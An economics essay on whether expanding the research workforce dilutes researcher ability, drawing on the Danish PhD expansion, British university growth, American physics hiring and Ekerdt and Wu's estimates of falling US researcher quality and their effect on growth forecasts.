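Comparative advantage in research is log research ability minus log other ability, so its covariance with log research ability is σ_R² − ρσ_Rσ_H. People with less comparative advantage enter research later. They tend to be weaker researchers than earlier entrants if this covariance is positive, and stronger if it is negative.

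Since ρ cannot exceed 1, entrants can be stronger only if ability varies more in other work than in research and the same people tend to be good at both. For example, if σ_R is 0.5 and σ_H is 1, ρ must be above 0.5. The ranking model of Bell and colleagues is the special case in which everyone earns the same outside research, so σ_H is zero and stronger entrants are ruled out by assumption.

The condition also assumes that researchers' pay is proportional to their ability. Shockley's observation that pay varies much less than output suggests otherwise. If pay rises only as ability to the power k, with k below one, entrants are stronger whenever kσ_R < ρσ_H. When research salaries vary little with ability, it is therefore more likely that the best potential researchers work elsewhere and that a general pay rise would bring some of them in. Fame and interesting problems may offset this, since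 they go mostly to the best researchers.

It is hard to tell which condition holds because, as Ekerdt and Wu note, the average and spread of pay in each occupation at a single date fit a model with correlated abilities as well as one with independent abilities. They therefore follow people who move between research and other work, assuming that these movers are close to the margin. Those who leave research earn slightly less than those who stay, which suggests weaker entrants among American graduates.

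Many people also choose careers by taste. If taste for research is unrelated to ability, a campaign that makes research more attractive brings in recruits of the same average quality as before. Taste seems to matter a great deal, since in the Danish data of Akcigit and colleagues, about 90 per cent of men with both a top-1-per-cent IQ and a father in the richest 5 per cent never started a PhD.

### Barriers that keep able people out

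Some people cannot enter the occupation that their ability or tastes would lead them to choose. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952 but could get work only as a legal secretary. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) adds discrimination and unequal access to training to a Roy model. White men made up 94 per cent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2010. Since innate talent is unlikely to have changed, Hsieh and colleagues infer that many able women and black men had been in the wrong jobs.

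When a barrier of this kind disappears, average ability falls in the group it kept out and rises in the group it favored. Law firms used to turn away most women, so only exceptionally able women became lawyers. As more women join, the average ability of female lawyers falls. The firms also hired men who were less able than the women they refused. As abler women get these jobs instead, the average ability of male lawyers rises. The selection effect disappears if people choose occupations only by taste.

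The effect on overall average ability depends on whether the number of posts also grows. In the ranking model, average ability is proportional to (P/n)^(1/α). Opening a profession to a second group, equal to the first in size and talent, doubles the pool P. With an α of 2, the results are as follows.

| Change | Average ability | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the posts, same pool | −29% | +41% |
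| Same posts, twice the pool | +41% | +41% |
| Twice the posts, twice the pool | No change | +100% |

Hsieh and colleagues attribute between 20 and 40 per cent of the growth in US market output per person from 1960 to 2010 to better allocation of talent. The estimate covers all occupations and has no separate figure for research, but it suggests that such barriers were large.

Lack of money is another barrier. PhD students in Denmark earn about 74 per cent as much as people of similar age and talent in ordinary jobs, and some families cannot afford the lost income. In the model of Akcigit and colleagues, 2 per cent of the population have the talent and the wish to do research but cannot afford the training, while 1 per cent are researchers. If all of them could afford it, universities would have three times as many willing candidates for the same number of places. By the ranking formula,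 the average talent of researchers would then rise by about 60 per cent.

Subsidies for students therefore raise the average, whereas extra places lower it. Akcigit and colleagues calculate that, to do most for growth, a government spending less than 0.6 per cent of GDP on research policy should put everything into subsidies for students. Extra places become worthwhile only above 1.2 per cent of GDP, and even at 2 per cent they should receive only 19 per cent of the money. The exact thresholds depend on how well the model fits Denmark, but subsidies come first because they improve the choice of candidates for existing places, while extra places go to weaker candidates.

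Many children never consider research. In a companion paper, whose abstract the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, Bell and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 per cent of American families are ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Test scores in early childhood explain relatively little of the gap. Growing up among inventors makes children much more likely to become inventors, though girls respond only to female inventors. Bell and colleagues call talented children who never get this exposure "lost Einsteins". They calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families.

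In their model, exposure is unrelated to ability, so raising the share of children who have it from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the number of inventors, the number of stars and the amount of innovation, while inventors' average quality stays the same. A tax cut, by contrast, mostly attracts people who were close to indifferent about becoming inventors, since stars would have entered anyway. However, the model holds inventors' pay fixed as their number grows. If the number of posts were limited, the new candidates would displace weaker ones and average quality would rise.

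Bell and colleagues propose a test to distinguish a lack of exposure from a barrier such as discrimination. A barrier that makes inventing harder screens out the weaker members of a group, so those who overcome it should be better than other inventors. A lack of exposure removes people regardless of ability, so those who remain should be about as good as other inventors. Inventors who are women, from minorities or from poor families do not have more citations per patent than other inventors, which favours the exposure explanation. The test works only if citations measure quality equally well in every group. If other inventors tend to overlook women's patents, a barrier such as discrimination could look like a lack of exposure.

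### Share of the population and number of researchers

With the constants left out, effective research input in the ranking model is

Z = P^(1/α) × n^(1−1/α)

The two exponents add up to one, so if the pool and the workforce both double, Z doubles and average ability stays the same. Dilution therefore depends on researchers' share of the population, while the parallelisation penalty, which applies to Z itself, grows with their number. With an α of 2 and a λ of 0.5, doubling the workforce within the same pool raises the flow of new ideas by 19 per cent. If the pool doubles too, the flow rises by 41 per cent, and it falls short of doubling only because of duplication.

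Dilution and duplication can also occur at different scales. A small country that raises the share of its population working in research from 1 to 2 per cent experiences the full dilution, because it recruits mainly from its own population. But it adds so few people to research worldwide that duplication hardly changes. Running more copies of one AI model would increase duplication without dilution, because it adds researchers without recruiting less able ones.

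Measuring researchers as a share of everyone who could have become one is important because their share of graduates can be misleading. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people first decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. When colleges expand, researchers can become a smaller share of graduates but a larger share of the labour force. If the marginal graduate has less general ability than earlier graduates, average research ability can fall even as research becomes more selective among graduates.

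### What speed adds

The formulas above ignore how fast a workforce grows. Rapid growth brings further problems, starting with the selection of recruits. In the table on noisy selection, incumbents selected by a test with a correlation of 0.75 averaged 5.7 times the ability of the pool. If the employer doubles the workforce using the same test, output rises by 67 per cent. If, in its hurry, it picks the second group at random from everyone else, output rises by only 17 per cent. Hasty screening would produce an increase between the two. Dilution is larger when the test gets worse during the expansion, although it is smaller when the test was always poor.

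The pool also takes time to grow. A PhD in Denmark takes about three years, after a two-year master's degree, and the childhood exposure that Bell and colleagues describe takes much longer to have an effect. In the short run, extra money may mainly raise the pay of existing researchers. Bell and colleagues cite a 1998 study by the economist Austan Goolsbee that found this for US research spending. Akcigit and colleagues find that research subsidies work faster than subsidies for students, because existing researchers can buy more equipment immediately. Student subsidies take about nine years to overtake them, but in the long run they raise growth one and a half times as much for the same money.

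Rapid growth through ordinary recruitment also concentrates the dilution in a few age groups. If researchers work for 40 years on average, as Akcigit and colleagues assume, and all recruits are new graduates, doubling the yearly intake would eventually double the workforce but would increase it by only 22 per cent in the first ten years. To double the workforce within ten years, universities would have to admit about 5.5 times as many people each year.

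Under the ranking formula with an α of 2.2, the average ability of these large cohorts would be 46 per cent of the average in earlier ones, compared with 73 per cent if the intake had only doubled. Total output would rise by 34 per cent over the decade, whereas the slow expansion would eventually have raised it by 46 per cent with the same number of researchers. An employer could reduce this loss by hiring older people who had already chosen other careers, if they could still do research. Otherwise the weaker cohorts would remain in the workforce for decades, even after the intake had returned to a sustainable level.

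## Evidence from enlarged PhD programmes and cohorts

The ranking model predicts that a country which suddenly trains many more researchers will get weaker ones. Denmark came close to testing this when its government required universities, from 2002, to double their yearly intake of PhD students. The country already held aptitude scores for most of its young men, and Akcigit and colleagues used them to see how the PhD students' scores changed as the number of places grew.

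### The Danish reform

Danish universities admitted about 1,200 PhD students a year up to 2002, rising gradually to about 2,400 in 2012. The government mainly wanted more students in science, technology, medicine and computing. The extra places were part of a wider programme, Innovation Danmark, which also gave universities more money and subsidised both PhD students and research in firms.

The scores come from a test that Danish conscripts have to take at 18. Akcigit and colleagues treat the result as an IQ score and a rough measure of research talent. They linked results for about 500,000 men, going back to 1995, to university records and patents. Almost no men in the lowest percentile started a PhD, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the middle and 6 to 7 per cent in the top percentile.

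Just before the reform, the average percentile of male PhD students was 83. Over the next ten years it fell by about 6 points, to 77. If half of the 2012 intake was as able as the whole intake of 2002, the other half must have averaged about 71. By this measure the additional students were clearly weaker than their predecessors, but still well above the average Danish man.

Denmark still had enough able people to fill its PhD places. The records cover roughly 27,000 men a year, so the top tenth by score contained about 2,700, more than the total number of PhD places. Over nine in ten men in the top percentile never started a PhD. The average score of entrants fell because the additional people who wanted a place and could afford to take it had lower scores.

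It is less certain that the reform caused the whole fall. Akcigit and colleagues report a statistical break in the trend, with the average percentile rising by 0.32 points a year from 1996 to 2003 and falling by 0.59 points a year from 2001 to 2012. But the standard error of the estimated rise is 0.49, so the true trend before the reform could have been anything from a fall of 0.6 points a year to a rise of 1.3. They also fitted both lines to three-year moving averages, which makes neighbouring years look more alike than they were and probably makes the estimates look too precise.

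The starting date of the test records may also matter. A man who took the test at 18 in 1995 was 25 in 2002, so most of the 2002 entrants with a score were 25 or younger. By 2012, entrants with a score could be as old as 35. If people who start a PhD young tend to be more able, the average score would have fallen as older starters entered the data, even if universities had not changed whom they admitted. Comparing men who started at the same age would avoid this problem.

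Women and people who grew up abroad do not take the test. The men's scores therefore overstate the fall in the average student's ability if universities filled many of the new places with able women or foreign students, and understate it if the extra women and foreign students were weaker than the extra men.

To support their explanation, Akcigit and colleagues simulated the actual mix of Danish policies in their model. Extra places lower the average in the model and subsidies raise it, so the average could have risen or fallen. Like the actual average, the simulated one fell by 6 points in ten years. They had set the model's parameters to match the average of 83 before the reform, but had not used the later scores.

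### What six percentiles are worth

A fall in the average percentile from 83 to 77 is a drop of between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation, or three to four IQ points. The resulting loss of research depends on how steeply output rises with the score. One estimate comes from simulations by Akcigit and colleagues, which compare the long-run effects of three ways to spend the same sum, about 0.25 per cent of Danish GDP.

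| Use of the money | Change in innovation | Average IQ percentile of PhD students |
|---|---|---|
| No new spending | 0% | 83 |
| Research subsidies | +6.4% | 84 |
| Subsidies for PhD students | +9.6% | 87 |
| Extra PhD places | +3.8% | 78 |

In the model, student subsidies do not change the number of researchers, so the 9.6 per cent gain in output comes from better selection of students, which raises them by four percentile points. At that rate, a fall of six points lowers output per researcher by about 13 per cent. A doubled intake would eventually produce 74 per cent more than the old one, and the additional students would each produce about three-quarters as much as the original ones.

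This loss is smaller than the ranking formula predicts. With the same tail exponent of 2.2, doubling the intake from an unchanged pool of candidates should lower the average by 27 per cent. If the model is right, the subsidies that Denmark introduced at the same time prevented about half of the predicted fall.

The estimate of 13 per cent assumes that a man's rank on the army test is also his rank in research talent. In the 2020 version of their study, Akcigit and colleagues found that among people with the same level of education, those with higher scores were more likely to patent, so the test does measure something relevant. But a test taken at 18 is unlikely to predict research ability perfectly. The figures below assume that average scores fell by a quarter of a standard deviation and, as in the earlier example of noisy selection, that the logarithm of research ability has a standard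 deviation of 1.

| Correlation between the test score and the logarithm of research ability | Fall in output per student | Rise in total output from a doubled intake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 86% |

The lower rows are more realistic, but they include only the loss that the test can detect. Universities also look at grades, references and earlier research. If the additional students were weaker in these respects too, the true loss was larger.

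A 13 per cent fall in ability among new students has little immediate effect on a country's researchers overall, because most of them trained earlier. If careers last 40 years, and the intake rose and its quality fell steadily between 2002 and 2012, the average ability of all Danish researchers would have fallen by only 2 to 3 per cent by 2012. It would continue to fall for decades as the larger cohorts replaced older ones.

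Patents give a more direct measure of output. Akcigit and colleagues found that the larger cohorts obtained more patents in total but fewer per person, as expected under dilution. However, according to the 2020 version, PhD graduates are most likely to lead a patented invention about 16 years after starting the degree. The data end in 2013, so they cover at most 11 years for students who started in 2002 and only one year for those who started in 2012. The comparison therefore covers only the beginning of these careers and may miss people who develop late.

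A change in the mix of subjects probably does not explain the fall. Such a change could also alter the average, because fewer than one in ten Danes with a PhD ever patent anything, but the government directed the expansion towards subjects such as technology and medicine, where patents are common.

The simulations rank extra places last among the three policies on cost. In *Unlocking Growth*, a summary on Bocconi University's website, Costa adds the condition that quality must not suffer when places expand. This is stricter than the model requires, since extra places raise innovation by 3.8 per cent even though average talent falls.

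The case for student subsidies depends on the estimate that about two-thirds of suitable candidates cannot afford a PhD. Akcigit and colleagues infer this from fathers' incomes and how weakly those incomes correlate with sons' scores. They do not observe anyone turning down a place for lack of money. In their model, if nearly everyone could afford a PhD, student subsidies would do little and research subsidies would be the better first choice.

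### British graduates after the Robbins report

A much larger expansion in Britain produced a smaller fall in average ability. In 1963 the Robbins report recommended a university place for every qualified young person and dismissed fears that this would lower students' average ability. The share of 17-to-30-year-olds in higher education rose from about 5 per cent in 1960 to 43 per cent in 2007. Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella (2022), in *College Education, Intelligence, and Disadvantage*, found that graduates' average intelligence fell by about 13 per cent of a standard deviation, or about two IQ points, between the 1960s and the 1990s.

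Under a strict ranking by ability, expanding from the top 5 per cent to the top 43 per cent would have lowered average ability by more than one standard deviation. The actual fall was much smaller because selection in the 1960s had depended heavily on family background, and many able people had not gone to university. Most such people still did not go after the expansion. *Should we keep expanding the number of university graduates?*, a summary of a later version of the study by the research institute RFBerlin, divides people into thirds by ability and by disadvantage. People in both the highest-ability third and the most disadvantaged third fell from 12.8 to 10.4 per cent of all graduates, while those in both the lowest-ability third and the most advantaged third rose from 5 to 7 per cent.

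Ichino and colleagues also found that average ability fell among people without degrees. Both averages can fall if the new graduates are more able than typical non-graduates but less able than earlier graduates, because their move from one group to the other lowers the average of each.

The study covers university graduates in general, most of whom never become researchers. It also uses tests that people took as adults, so university itself may account for part of a graduate's score. The study is still relevant to research because it shows that the size of an expansion does not determine the size of the dilution. How well universities selected students before the expansion, and which new candidates they then attract, can matter more.

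### Physics appointments from 1963 to 1975

In *Little science, big science revisited*, Stephen Cole and Meyer used the rapid boom and bust in American physics to test Price's claim that eminent scientists multiply more slowly than scientists as a whole. They counted the new assistant professors each year from 1963 to 1975 in physics departments that granted PhDs. The number rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell sharply.

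Cole and Meyer calculated the proportion of each year's appointees who published work that was cited at least once within three years of their appointment. If rapid hiring had brought in weaker physicists, this proportion should have fallen during the boom and recovered afterwards, but it stayed roughly constant. They concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute to the field rises in proportion to the number who enter it.

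Including the bust makes the test much stronger. Journals multiplied and citation habits changed over these years, and either change could have hidden a decline in quality during the boom. But a steady trend like these is unlikely to cancel an effect that lowers the proportion and then raises it.

The test is weaker at detecting changes among the best physicists, because it measures only whether they receive at least one citation. If citations arrive at random, a physicist who can expect 10 in three years is almost certain to receive at least one, and one who can expect only 4 has a 98 per cent chance. A cohort of the second kind would therefore look nearly as good as a cohort of the first. With expected citations of 1 and 0.4, the chances are 63 and 33 per cent, and the difference would be obvious.

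Many physics papers at the time received few citations or none, so Cole and Meyer would probably have noticed a large influx of people who published nothing of interest. But Price was concerned with eminent scientists, and the share of people with fifty citations could have fallen while the share with one stayed constant. Counting the highly cited physicists in each cohort would have tested his claim more directly.

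American universities were also training many more physicists in the 1960s. In the ranking model, average ability stays the same if the pool of candidates grows as fast as the number of posts, so a constant proportion during the boom is consistent with ability mattering a great deal. During the bust, however, departments had more candidates for each post and could be more selective, so the proportion should have risen. It did not, which suggests either that departments could not tell who would do useful work or that a single citation was too easy to get.

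### Why cohorts are hard to compare

Cohorts that entered in different years cannot be compared at both the same level of experience and the same calendar year, because the calendar year equals the year of entry plus the years of experience. Students who started in 2002 had ten years of experience in 2012, while those who started in 2012 reached that point only in 2022. A comparison at equal experience may therefore reflect changes over time in funding, journals and the difficulty of finding new ideas, and a comparison in the same calendar year sets experienced researchers against less experienced ones.

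More data do not solve this problem. Suppose that output changes by a per cent with each year of experience, p per cent with each calendar year and c per cent with each later year of entry. For any number k, the values a + k, p − k and c + k fit the data just as well as a, p and c, because the changes cancel out.

Suppose, for example, that each cohort produces 2 per cent less than the one before it at every career stage, and that individuals' output stays level as they age. One explanation is that each cohort is 2 per cent weaker than the last and experience makes no difference (a = 0, p = 0, c = −2). Another is that all cohorts are equally able and experience adds 2 per cent a year, but ideas get 2 per cent harder for everyone to find each year (a = 2, p = −2, c = 0). Both explanations predict the same output for every researcher in every year, so an economist can choose between them only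 with other evidence, such as a direct measure of how much people improve with experience.

Only steady trends have this problem. A sudden break between cohorts, or a fall followed by a recovery, does not disappear when k changes. The boom and bust in American physics is therefore more informative than a long, smooth expansion would have been, and so is the change in the Danish trend after 2002, if the break is real. Another advantage of the Danish scores is that nearly everyone took the test at the same age, before any research training. Ranking each man within his own age group also removes any general rise or fall in scores over time.

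Comparisons between cohorts are also misleading because weak researchers tend to leave early. Suppose that every cohort starts with 50 people who produce 10 units a year and 50 who produce 4, for an average of 7. If half of the weaker group leave within ten years, the average among those who remain rises to 8. Once all the weaker researchers have left, it is 10. Someone who compares the newest cohort, averaging 7, with the oldest, averaging 10, may conclude that recruits have become 30 per cent less productive, although both cohorts started out identical.

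Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, found this selective attrition in 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. Citations per article fell steadily throughout a career when the researchers compared each author only with the same person at other ages and separated first authors, who usually do most of the work, from last authors, who usually run the laboratory. Without these adjustments, citations per article rose and then fell.

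The youngest first authors received 19 more citations per article than the oldest, a difference equal to 65 per cent of the average. For last authors the difference was 14 citations, or 48 per cent. Much of this decline with age was not visible in the raw figures, because the older authors who were still publishing were more able than average. Yu and colleagues warn funders that moving money from older to younger scientists supports people at a more creative age but also pays for more researchers of low ability.

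A simple comparison of young and old cohorts can therefore make the young look better or worse than they are. Citations per article decline with age, which favours young cohorts, but their average is also pulled down by weaker members who have not yet left. Article counts understate young cohorts both because these weaker members remain and because output per person peaks only after 21 to 25 years of experience. Yu and colleagues also checked whether older scientists' papers were cited less because they worked with more students, and found that this could not explain the whole decline.

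Researchers can reduce the bias by following everyone who entered, counting those who leave as producing nothing, and comparing cohorts after the same number of years. Cole and Meyer's method comes close, because they calculated the proportion for all new appointees, including those who were never cited. Even this approach may not be enough if expansion changes who leaves. In a growing field, weak researchers can find jobs and continue to publish occasionally, whereas weak researchers who enter just before a bust may have to leave. Ten years later, the boom cohort's published papers could look worse on average even if the cohort was equally able at the start.

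### Weaker recruits or thinner training

A large cohort can also produce less per person because each student got less attention. Suppose Denmark had 48,000 researchers in 2002, which is what 1,200 entrants a year and 40-year careers would give. As annual intake rose steadily to double its 2002 level by 2012, the total would have grown by only about an eighth, so each established researcher would have had nearly 80 per cent more new students to train. Universities could hire more supervisors with their extra funding, but experienced ones would still have been scarce.

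Crowding could also change what students learn. In a physics class of a hundred, calculations are easier to teach and mark than essays on open questions. As classes grow, quantum mechanics lecturers might therefore spend less time on what the theory means and more on standard calculations.

If large classes changed in this way while small classes in the same years did not, crowding would be a more likely cause than a general change of taste among physicists. Even then, the students would not necessarily become worse researchers. Practice in calculation might make many of them more productive, at least on problems that their teachers already knew how to pose. The harm would be to work on the foundations of the theory, and citation counts might barely reflect that harm if few physicists worked on such questions.

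More supervisors or smaller classes would help if the problem is thinner training, while weaker recruitment calls for better selection or student subsidies. The two problems should also be distinguishable in the data. Poor training can make everyone in a cohort less productive, including its best members, whereas an influx of weaker recruits does not affect the best members' productivity. If a cohort is larger than the one before it but produces fewer outstanding researchers, that would therefore suggest a problem with training.

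The fall in patents per student could reflect both weaker entrants and crowded laboratories. The Danish test scores are a clearer measure of entrants' ability, because the men took the test at 18, before crowding could affect them. If the fall in patents per student is much larger than the 7 to 22 per cent that the test scores imply, crowding, a shortage of equipment or weaknesses that the test does not measure must explain the rest.

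## How much of the fall in US research productivity comes from weaker researchers

The United States has been enlarging its research workforce for decades, but economic growth has not sped up. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of total factor productivity by the effective number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu cite their finding that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Because growth has been flat or falling, each effective researcher now adds at most about a twenty-third as much to the growth rate as in the 1930s. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in many industries, using several measures of output, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. That conclusion depends on their count of effective researchers already accounting for any change in researcher quality.

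### Dividing research spending by a wage

The "effective number" of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of college-educated men, which is meant to allow for changes in researchers' ability. Ekerdt and Wu point out that dividing by researchers' own average pay would cancel out ability and leave only the headcount. Because the divisor covers all male graduates, each researcher counts for more if researchers' pay rises relative to that of other graduates. But if all graduates become less able, spending and the average wage fall together, and the effective number stays the same. According to Ekerdt and Wu, most of the decline in researchers' ability comes from this general decline among graduates. As a check, they compared the effective number since 1960 with their own simple count of researchers, and the two rose by similar proportions.

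### Researchers, graduates and people who change jobs

Ekerdt and Wu count someone as a researcher if they have a degree, work in science, engineering or a related occupation, and report research or development as their main activity. The last condition matters because in a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40 per cent of people mainly do research. The National Survey of College Graduates has recorded people's main activity only since 1993, so for earlier years Ekerdt and Wu apply each occupation's share of researchers to census data. In the 2024 draft of their study, the number of researchers rises about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, much faster than the labour force.

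| | 1960 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates as a share of the labour force | 10.5% | 37.0% |
| Researchers as a share of graduates | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Researchers as a share of the labour force | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The 2026 version runs to 2021 and handles the occupational shares differently. Its figures by sex and race imply a rise from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent of the labour force, a somewhat larger proportional increase than in the earlier version. In both versions, the research workforce grew because more people graduated from college, even though a shrinking share of graduates went into research.

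In the model, each graduate has a general ability, which is equally useful in research and other graduate work, and a specific ability for each kind of work. The estimate of ability has two parts because college expansion changes graduates' general ability, while the choice between research and other work changes researchers' specific ability.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate specific ability from people who changed jobs between 2010 and 2015, whom they treat as close to the margin. Researchers about to leave research earned about 8 per cent less than those who stayed. Other graduates about to enter research earned about 20 per cent more than those who stayed in other work. When adjusted for sex and race, the differences are 5.2 and 13.4 per cent in the 2026 version. The larger Current Population Survey shows a similar pattern among scientists and engineers.

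People close to the margin are thus below average for researchers but above average for other graduates. Reproducing both facts in the model requires a correlation of 0.96 between the two specific abilities, and slightly more variation in research ability (a standard deviation of 0.26 in logarithms) than in ability for other work (0.21). By the condition from the Roy model, entrants are weaker than incumbents, because 0.26 is more than 0.96 × 0.21. But a smaller share of graduates worked in research in 2017 than in 1960, so research lost people at this margin, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

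The fall comes from general ability, and there are no job changers from whom to estimate it. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the people with the most general ability go to college first. As colleges expand, they admit less able people, so the range of ability among graduates widens and their pay becomes more unequal. Between 1960 and 2017, the variance of log pay rose by 0.21 among researchers and by 0.24 among other graduates. The model can match these increases only if general ability has a standard deviation of 1.3 in logarithms, which means that someone one standard deviation above the median has nearly four times the median person's general ability. When ability varies this much, expanding from the top 10.5 per cent of the population to the top 37 per cent lowers the average a great deal.

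Overall, researchers' average ability falls by 48.9 per cent between 1960 and 2017 in the 2024 draft, and by 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021 in the July 2026 version. Re-estimating the model on 1,000 resampled data sets changes the newer figure by only a few percentage points, but this measures sampling error and cannot detect a wrong assumption. The halving depends on rising pay inequality and on the assumption about who goes to college. The comparison of job changers contributes almost nothing to it, although it seems to be the most direct evidence on marginal researchers.

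### Six times the people at half the ability

If the number of researchers has risen sixfold since 1960 and their average ability has halved, effective research input has tripled. If growth has stayed the same, output per researcher has fallen to a sixth of its 1960 level, but output per unit of ability has fallen only to a third. Because the causes of the fall multiply, logarithms can be used to calculate each one's share. The logarithm of 2 is 39 per cent of the logarithm of 6, so a halving of ability would account for about two-fifths of the fall since 1960. Other causes, such as duplicated work and harder problems, would account for the rest. The same halving would account for only about a fifth of the 23-fold change since the 1930s, although ability may also have changed before 1960.

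Correcting for ability also changes the estimate of φ, the knowledge elasticity. If growth is steady and λ is 1, the idea production function implies that

φ = 1 − (growth rate of effective research input ÷ growth rate of total factor productivity)

In their main illustration, Ekerdt and Wu assume that productivity grows at 1.5 per cent a year and the number of researchers at about 2.6 per cent. Ignoring ability gives a φ of −0.72. But a fall in average ability of 48.9 per cent over 57 years is about 1.2 per cent a year, so effective research input grew at only about 1.4 per cent a year, and φ rises to 0.07. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, this change in φ raises the long-run growth rate of income per person in Charles Jones's model from 0.58 to 1.08 per cent. If two economies grew at these rates, the ratio of the faster one's income per person to the slower one's would double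 every 138 years.

In the model, steady growth is proportional to the growth of effective input. The share of people in research cannot rise forever, and once it is constant, effective input grows only as fast as the population, at a future rate of 1 per cent. If past growth of 1.5 per cent required input to grow at 2.6 per cent, growth will fall to 0.58 per cent. If input really grew at 1.4 per cent, growth will fall only to 1.08 per cent.

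Ekerdt and Wu therefore call dilution a transitional source of diminishing returns and a low φ a permanent one. Dilution's drag on growth is temporary, but average ability does not return to its earlier level.

The new version adds the parallelisation penalty λ to the equation, which changes φ but not the forecast for long-run growth. This growth equals λ times population growth divided by 1 − φ. If λ is 0.5, the correction for ability raises φ from 0.14 to about 0.5, and the growth forecast still rises from 0.58 to 1.08 per cent. The sign of φ is therefore a poor guide to the correction's effect. In slides from 2025, Ekerdt and Wu describe the correction as a move from fishing out to standing on the shoulders of giants, meaning that existing knowledge helps new research. But if productivity growth were 1 per cent instead of 1.5, φ would rise from about −1.6 to only −0.4, and fishing out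 would still predominate.

The size of the revision to growth is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast the workforce grew. At 2.6 per cent a year, a workforce becomes a little over four times as large in 57 years, while a sixfold increase requires 3.1 per cent. At 3.1 per cent, with the same fall in ability, the correction raises φ from −1.1 to −0.3 and predicted long-run growth from 0.48 to 0.76 per cent. That is an increase in growth of about 60 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the draft.

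Other choices matter at least as much. Ekerdt and Wu note that the aggregate figures of Bloom and colleagues suggest a φ of −2.1, whereas Michael Peters (2019) estimated 0.88 from the resettlement of expelled populations in post-war Germany.

### Test scores and patents

Two sources of evidence do not depend on pay. The first is a comparison of aptitude scores between two cohorts of American scientists and engineers, in which the later cohort did worse. Ekerdt and Wu find this both among everyone who ever worked in science or engineering and among only those who spent more than half of their working hours there. However, the two surveys began only 18 years apart and many scientists and engineers do no research, so the result is much stronger evidence that average researcher quality fell than that it halved.

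The patent evidence appears to measure how much of the fall comes from weaker researchers. Later cohorts of inventors have fewer citations to the patents from their first ten years than inventors who received their first patent in the 1980s.

| First patent | Citations, relative to the 1980s cohort | After adjusting for technology and number of co-inventors |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | −13% | −13% |
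| 2000s | −30% | −29% |
| 2010s | −43% | −42% |

They also counted breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. The later cohorts had fewer of these too, but the choice of technology matters more for this measure. Adjusting for technology and co-inventors shrinks the gap by about 30 per cent for the 2010s cohort and nearly eliminates it for the 1990s cohort.

Ekerdt and Wu's caveat about experience is more serious than the small differences in average experience between cohorts suggest, because they compare inventors whose patents were granted in the same year. The later cohort is less experienced in every such comparison. In 1995, for example, an inventor from the 1990s cohort had at most five years of experience, while one from the 1980s cohort had at least six. The later cohort also consists of newcomers, while the earlier one consists of people who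 stayed in the field and may be more able for that reason, as Yu and colleagues found among biomedical authors.

The data include only the first ten years of each career, so inventors from the 1980s and the 2010s never appear in the same year. The 43 per cent gap between them is therefore calculated by chaining three comparisons between neighbouring cohorts. A constant advantage of survivors over newcomers would appear as a steady decline from decade to decade, even if recruits had not become weaker. The actual decline is fairly steady, so the patents are consistent with either explanation.

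Another difficulty is that Fort and colleagues found a rise in patents per unit of research input at firms, when a halving of ability should have caused a fall. Both findings could be right if patents became easier to get, but then citations and patent counts would both be doubtful measures of ability over long periods.

Data from 18 rich countries show trends similar to the American ones. Between 1980 and 2010, the share of the population working as researchers doubled in these countries, while the share of graduates working as researchers fell by about a fifth. Productivity growth did not increase. Ekerdt and Wu have no comparable estimate of researchers' ability in these countries, so the figures cannot separate the effect of weaker researchers from that of harder problems.

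### Talent, training and immigration

The estimate that researchers' average ability halved assumes that each generation has the same distribution of talent. Ekerdt and Wu need this assumption because a general rise in pay could reflect either greater ability or a higher price for the same ability. They therefore measure only the effect of who becomes a researcher. If better schools and health had made everyone 20 per cent more able, researchers' average ability would have fallen by 40 per cent instead of 50, and effective research input would have risen 3.6-fold. Ideas would then have become harder to find than their correction suggests.

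They also assume that ability is log-normal. Many economists prefer the Fréchet distribution in such models because it makes the mathematics easier, but it implies that average ability in an occupation always falls by 1 per cent when pay per unit of ability there rises by 1 per cent. With a log-normal distribution, the direction and size of the effect can be estimated from the data. However, extending the estimate back to 1960 also depends on the log-normal assumption, because the job changers whose pay helps to identify the effect date from half a century later.

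Immigration could have offset some of the dilution by enlarging the pool of talent. The 2026 figures imply that people born abroad made up about 13 per cent of US researchers in 1970 and 31 per cent in 2021. Over this shorter period, the standard model estimates that average ability fell by 37.6 per cent. Ekerdt and Wu also tested the opposite extreme, in which every difference in pay and career between immigrants and people born in the United States reflects ability, and the fall shrank only to 31.7 per cent. They consider that assumption unrealistic, because it would make the average immigrant researcher as able as someone at the 95th percentile of American-born workers. The same exercise for sex and race gives a fall of 53.1 per cent since 1960, almost the same as the standard estimate.

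These tests still use pay to measure ability. If visas tie immigrants to their employers and hold down their wages, the calculation understates what immigrants contribute. More generally, Shockley's figures suggest that researchers' pay could differ by less than their research output.

### Pay inequality and selection into college

A more serious weakness is that pay can become more unequal for reasons unrelated to recruitment. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the whole increase in inequality among graduates to selection, though they acknowledge that pay also became more unequal, by less, among workers without degrees. The increase was about as large among researchers under 35 as among all researchers, so an ageing profession with a few rich inventors can't be the only cause. Nearly all of the increase occurred within occupations, so it doesn't come from a changing mix of them. Neither check rules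 out a higher premium for the best people in each occupation, which would spread out pay even if the same people had been doing the same jobs.

The sensitivity figures in the 2026 version imply that if a tenth of the increase in both groups came from something other than selection, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15 per cent smaller, or roughly 45 per cent instead of 52.6. The model fits the changes in inequality better than the levels. In the 2024 draft, the variance of researchers' log pay in 1960 is 0.35 in the model and 0.20 in the data. Ekerdt and Wu point out that the surveys miss some of the highest earners.

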